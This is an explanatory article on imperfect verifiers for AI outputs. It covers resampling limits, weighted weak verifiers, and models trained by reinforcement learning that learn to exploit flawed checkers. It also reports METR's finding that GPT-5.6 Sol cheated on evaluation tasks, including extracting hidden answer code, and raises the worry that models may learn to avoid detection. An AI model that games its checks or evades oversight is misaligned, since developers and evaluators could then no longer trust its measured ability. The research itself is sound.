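| Attempts allowed | Problems with an accepted answer | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 540 | 425 | 115 | 79% |
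| 2 | 698 | 508 | 190 | 73% |
| 5 | 873 | 554 | 319 | 63% |
| Unlimited | 1,000 | 580 | 420 | 58% |

The verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers on every attempt, but the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 79% on the first attempt to 21% on the fifth. This happens because the first attempts solve most of the easy problems, so later attempts are mostly on hard ones. The record of a verdict should therefore include the number of attempts.

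More attempts solve more problems but also let through more wrong answers, so the best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, two attempts are best in this example. If it does four times as much harm, even one attempt does more harm than good on average. A sound verifier avoids this trade-off because it never accepts a wrong answer.

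Benedikt Stroebl, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan described this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* and tested it on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier and a much larger set of tests to decide which programs were really correct. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and at least 50 per MBPP task.

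Among programs that passed the original tests, those written by weaker models were more likely to fail the larger set. For some weak models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so those models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts. The researchers also calculated the best number of attempts on HumanEval for four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. It was five or fewer for all four when the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one.

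Their estimates for Llama 3.1 8B resemble the example above. The model succeeded on about 87% of its attempts at 58% of the tasks, and on about 13% of its attempts at the rest. The tests accepted about a quarter of its wrong programs. By the same calculation, the share of accepted programs that are correct would fall from 84% with one attempt to 72% with unlimited attempts.

Some of the programs counted as wrong are arguably correct, because the tasks often don't specify how to handle unusual cases. For example, one task doesn't make clear whether a program may raise an error when given an empty list. The models are also old. But the limit follows from the arithmetic and applies to any verifier that accepts some wrong answers.

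### Combining weak verifiers

One proposed response is to combine several weak verifiers into a much better one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called Weaver that does this. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and 33 open models scored the answers. Weaver turns the scores into accept or reject votes, drops the least useful verifiers, and gives more weight to those it estimates are more accurate.

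Weaver makes these estimates using correct labels for only about 1% of the questions, which the team needed to estimate how often the generator was right. If two verifiers' errors are independent, how often they agree depends on how accurate each one is, so Weaver can work out the individual accuracies from the agreement rates of many pairs. It then combines the votes using Bayes' rule and picks the answer most likely to be correct.

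| | Average of four benchmarks | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Answer with the best plain average from ten verifiers | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect selection from the 100 answers | 91.9% | 81.0% |

Weaver achieved most of the improvement possible from selection. The plain average did poorly, which shows how much the weights mattered. Weaver still fell an average of 4.2 percentage points short of perfect selection, and 8.9 points short on GPQA Diamond's difficult science questions. Adding verifiers helped less and less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to shared errors on hard questions. Weaver also had trouble with very hard problems, for which few of the 100 answers were correct.

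Weaver chooses the best of a fixed set of answers rather than stopping at the first one that passes, so its results don't contradict those of Stroebl et al. A better verifier raises the limit but doesn't remove it. In the example of 1,000 problems, reducing f from 20% to 5% would raise the share correct with unlimited attempts from 58% to 75%.

A system can also repair candidates as well as select among them. Tomihari and Ichikawa's repair method solved some programming problems for which every original candidate was wrong, but the overall gain was small. With the model Gemma 4 31B, accuracy on the LiveCodeBench benchmark rose from 87.6% to 88.9%.

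### Training against a verifier

Trying again leaves the generator unchanged, but reinforcement learning can teach it to produce the very errors that its verifier accepts.

The effect of an imperfect verifier on training depends on the kind of errors it makes. A common training method compares the reward for each response with the average reward for several responses to the same question. If the verifier's errors are random, it rewards a correct response with probability a and a wrong one with probability f, so correct responses earn a − f more on average. With a = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. Learning is slower, but training still favors correct responses. However, if wrong responses of a certain kind always pass, the generator can earn more by producing that kind.

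*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of verifier errors in reinforcement learning. In the examples below, the damage depended on the type of error and the model. In one study of random errors, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. In another study, researchers deliberately made a verifier accept any answer containing a particular word. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the verifier didn't have this flaw.

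### Rule-based and model-based checkers

In maths training, a checker usually compares the model's final answer with an answer key. A rule-based checker uses fixed rules to decide whether the two match, while a model-based checker asks a language model. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared both kinds in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. More than 99% of the answers that the rule-based checkers accepted were correct. But on average these checkers rejected 14% of correct answers, typically because of how the answers were formatted. This share was larger when the models that generated the answers were stronger.

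The team then had a small model recheck every answer that the rules rejected. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with several checkers and measured its accuracy on six maths benchmarks:

| Checker used in training | Best average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% |
| Rules only | 55.0% |
| Rules, then a small general-purpose model | 57.3% |
| Rules, then the same small model trained to check answers | 55.6% |

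The specially trained checker did better than the general-purpose version in tests before it was used as a reward. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it recognised 62% of the correct ones, compared with 49%, and its acceptances were more reliable. But after about 450 steps of training the generator, the checker's rewards rose sharply while GPT-4o's marks for the same generator did not, and those marks later fell steeply. The generator had learned to write responses that passed without containing a real answer. The table leaves out this collapse because it shows only the best point in each run.

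This problem didn't appear when the general-purpose checker was used in training, but the checker accepted many bad answers when the team tested it on such answers directly. Huang, Zeng and colleagues suspect that their generator wasn't capable enough to find the checker's weaknesses. One successful training run is therefore weak evidence that a checker is safe to use with a stronger generator. A checker that gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning did better, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

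The best choice of checker also depends on the type of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found little difference between rule-based and model-based checkers when most answers were numbers or simple expressions, but a strong model-based checker was much more useful when the answers were complex mathematical objects.

For tasks without an answer key, the results of training can depend heavily on the strength of the judge. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models trained to meet lists of criteria for medical answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps, and by step 450 the model had lost a quarter of its gain. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the score reached 0.316 at the end of training and was still rising.

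### A case where the true score is known

In most training runs, nobody knows the true quality of every response. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task where a program can calculate it. A model explains why an access policy allowed or blocked a request by naming the details that determined the decision, such as the user's role. The program can identify exactly which details mattered.

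One of their flawed verifiers checks only whether the named details are enough to determine the decision, so naming irrelevant ones doesn't lower the score. A model trained with this verifier named more and more details, and one explanation named eight when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.940, but the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. When the team trained with the true score instead, that score rose to an average of 0.871 over two runs. Adding trivial truths to the Whitlock biography had a similar effect on its score, but in this case the model learned to pad its explanations through training.

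A third verifier checked only whether the model stated the right decision. Nearly every response already did, so the rewards were almost all the same, and the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. A verifier can therefore fail in training even when the model doesn't exploit it.

### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

How evaluators score exploited tests can also change the measured ability of a finished model. METR (2026) encountered this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted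 hidden code that described the expected answer.

The estimate depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as failure may underestimate the model, which might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

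METR relied on other evidence to judge the model's general level. The long-term trend and benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI suggested that it was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

### Tests kept out of training

Developers can look for exploitation with tests that are not used in training or selection. In one study covered by Gupta and Joshi, weak programming tests raised the reward in training by about 8.4 points, which would have looked like progress if separate tests had not shown that accuracy hardly changed.

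Testing a model on new problems may not reveal a flaw in the verifier if the same verifier marks them. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes a model trained to write programs that Dafny can verify. Its rewards on unseen problems fell behind those on its training problems, which suggests that it had learned patterns specific to the training set. But if a model can exploit a flaw in the verifier on every problem, both sets of rewards will rise together, and detecting the flaw requires a different check. The faulty eigenvalue program, for instance, earned full marks until a verifier tested it on inputs unlike those in the benchmark.

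However, a lower score on separate tests doesn't prove exploitation. Yu and colleagues used strengthened tests to show that the original tests in SWE-bench Verified were weak, but they didn't show that the agents had learned to exploit them.

Separate tests also lose value with repeated use. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that scores best on a separate test, that test has become part of the selection.

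### Fresh audits

People can also check a random sample of accepted outputs. The sample has to come from the current generator, because the check's error rates can change greatly when the generator changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a verifier worked without an answer key, and the share of wrong answers it accepted (f) rose from 32% to 83% as the generators became stronger. The study didn't involve reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence of what happens during training.

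A small audit can reveal a common problem but not a rare one. If experts check 100 randomly chosen accepted outputs and find no errors, up to 3% of all accepted outputs could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. This figure assumes that the experts judge all 100 correctly.

Finding a flaw in a verifier doesn't stop the generator from exploiting it. In the arithmetic experiments that Gupta and Joshi describe, models that would have stalled kept improving, though more slowly, when a perfect verifier replaced the flawed one on every tenth training step. Preventing the worst collapses required a perfect verifier on every second step, and even then the model kept exploiting the flaw. People couldn't check that many outputs in a large training run.

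Auditing the verifier before training may save resources. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their verifiers on pairs of explanations whose true quality they knew. The verifier that ignored irrelevant details preferred the worse explanation 21% of the time, and the one that checked only the decision did so 50% of the time. These audits and a short trial run together predicted what kind of failure each verifier would cause, but not how severe it would be. The experiments used small models and a narrow task, and most developers don't have the exact scores needed to build such an audit.

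### Verifiers updated during training

A developer can retrain the verifier as new errors appear, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2. The best evidence in the survey by Gupta and Joshi comes from a study that retrained a judge on inputs it had wrongly accepted. Over ten training runs, the average number of false accepts fell from 655 to 42, and the retrained judges prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judges. But a new search found other inputs that the retrained judges accepted between 9% and 31% of the time, and the study used only one pairing of generator and judge. Only seven studies in the survey tested defences against exploitable false accepts during training, each on a single task or a few models.

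Repeated updating can also make the remaining errors harder to detect. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was obvious enough to notice, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious problems. METR warns that if later models appear to misbehave much less, they may have learned to avoid detection, and outsiders can't rule this out with an ordinary pre-release evaluation.
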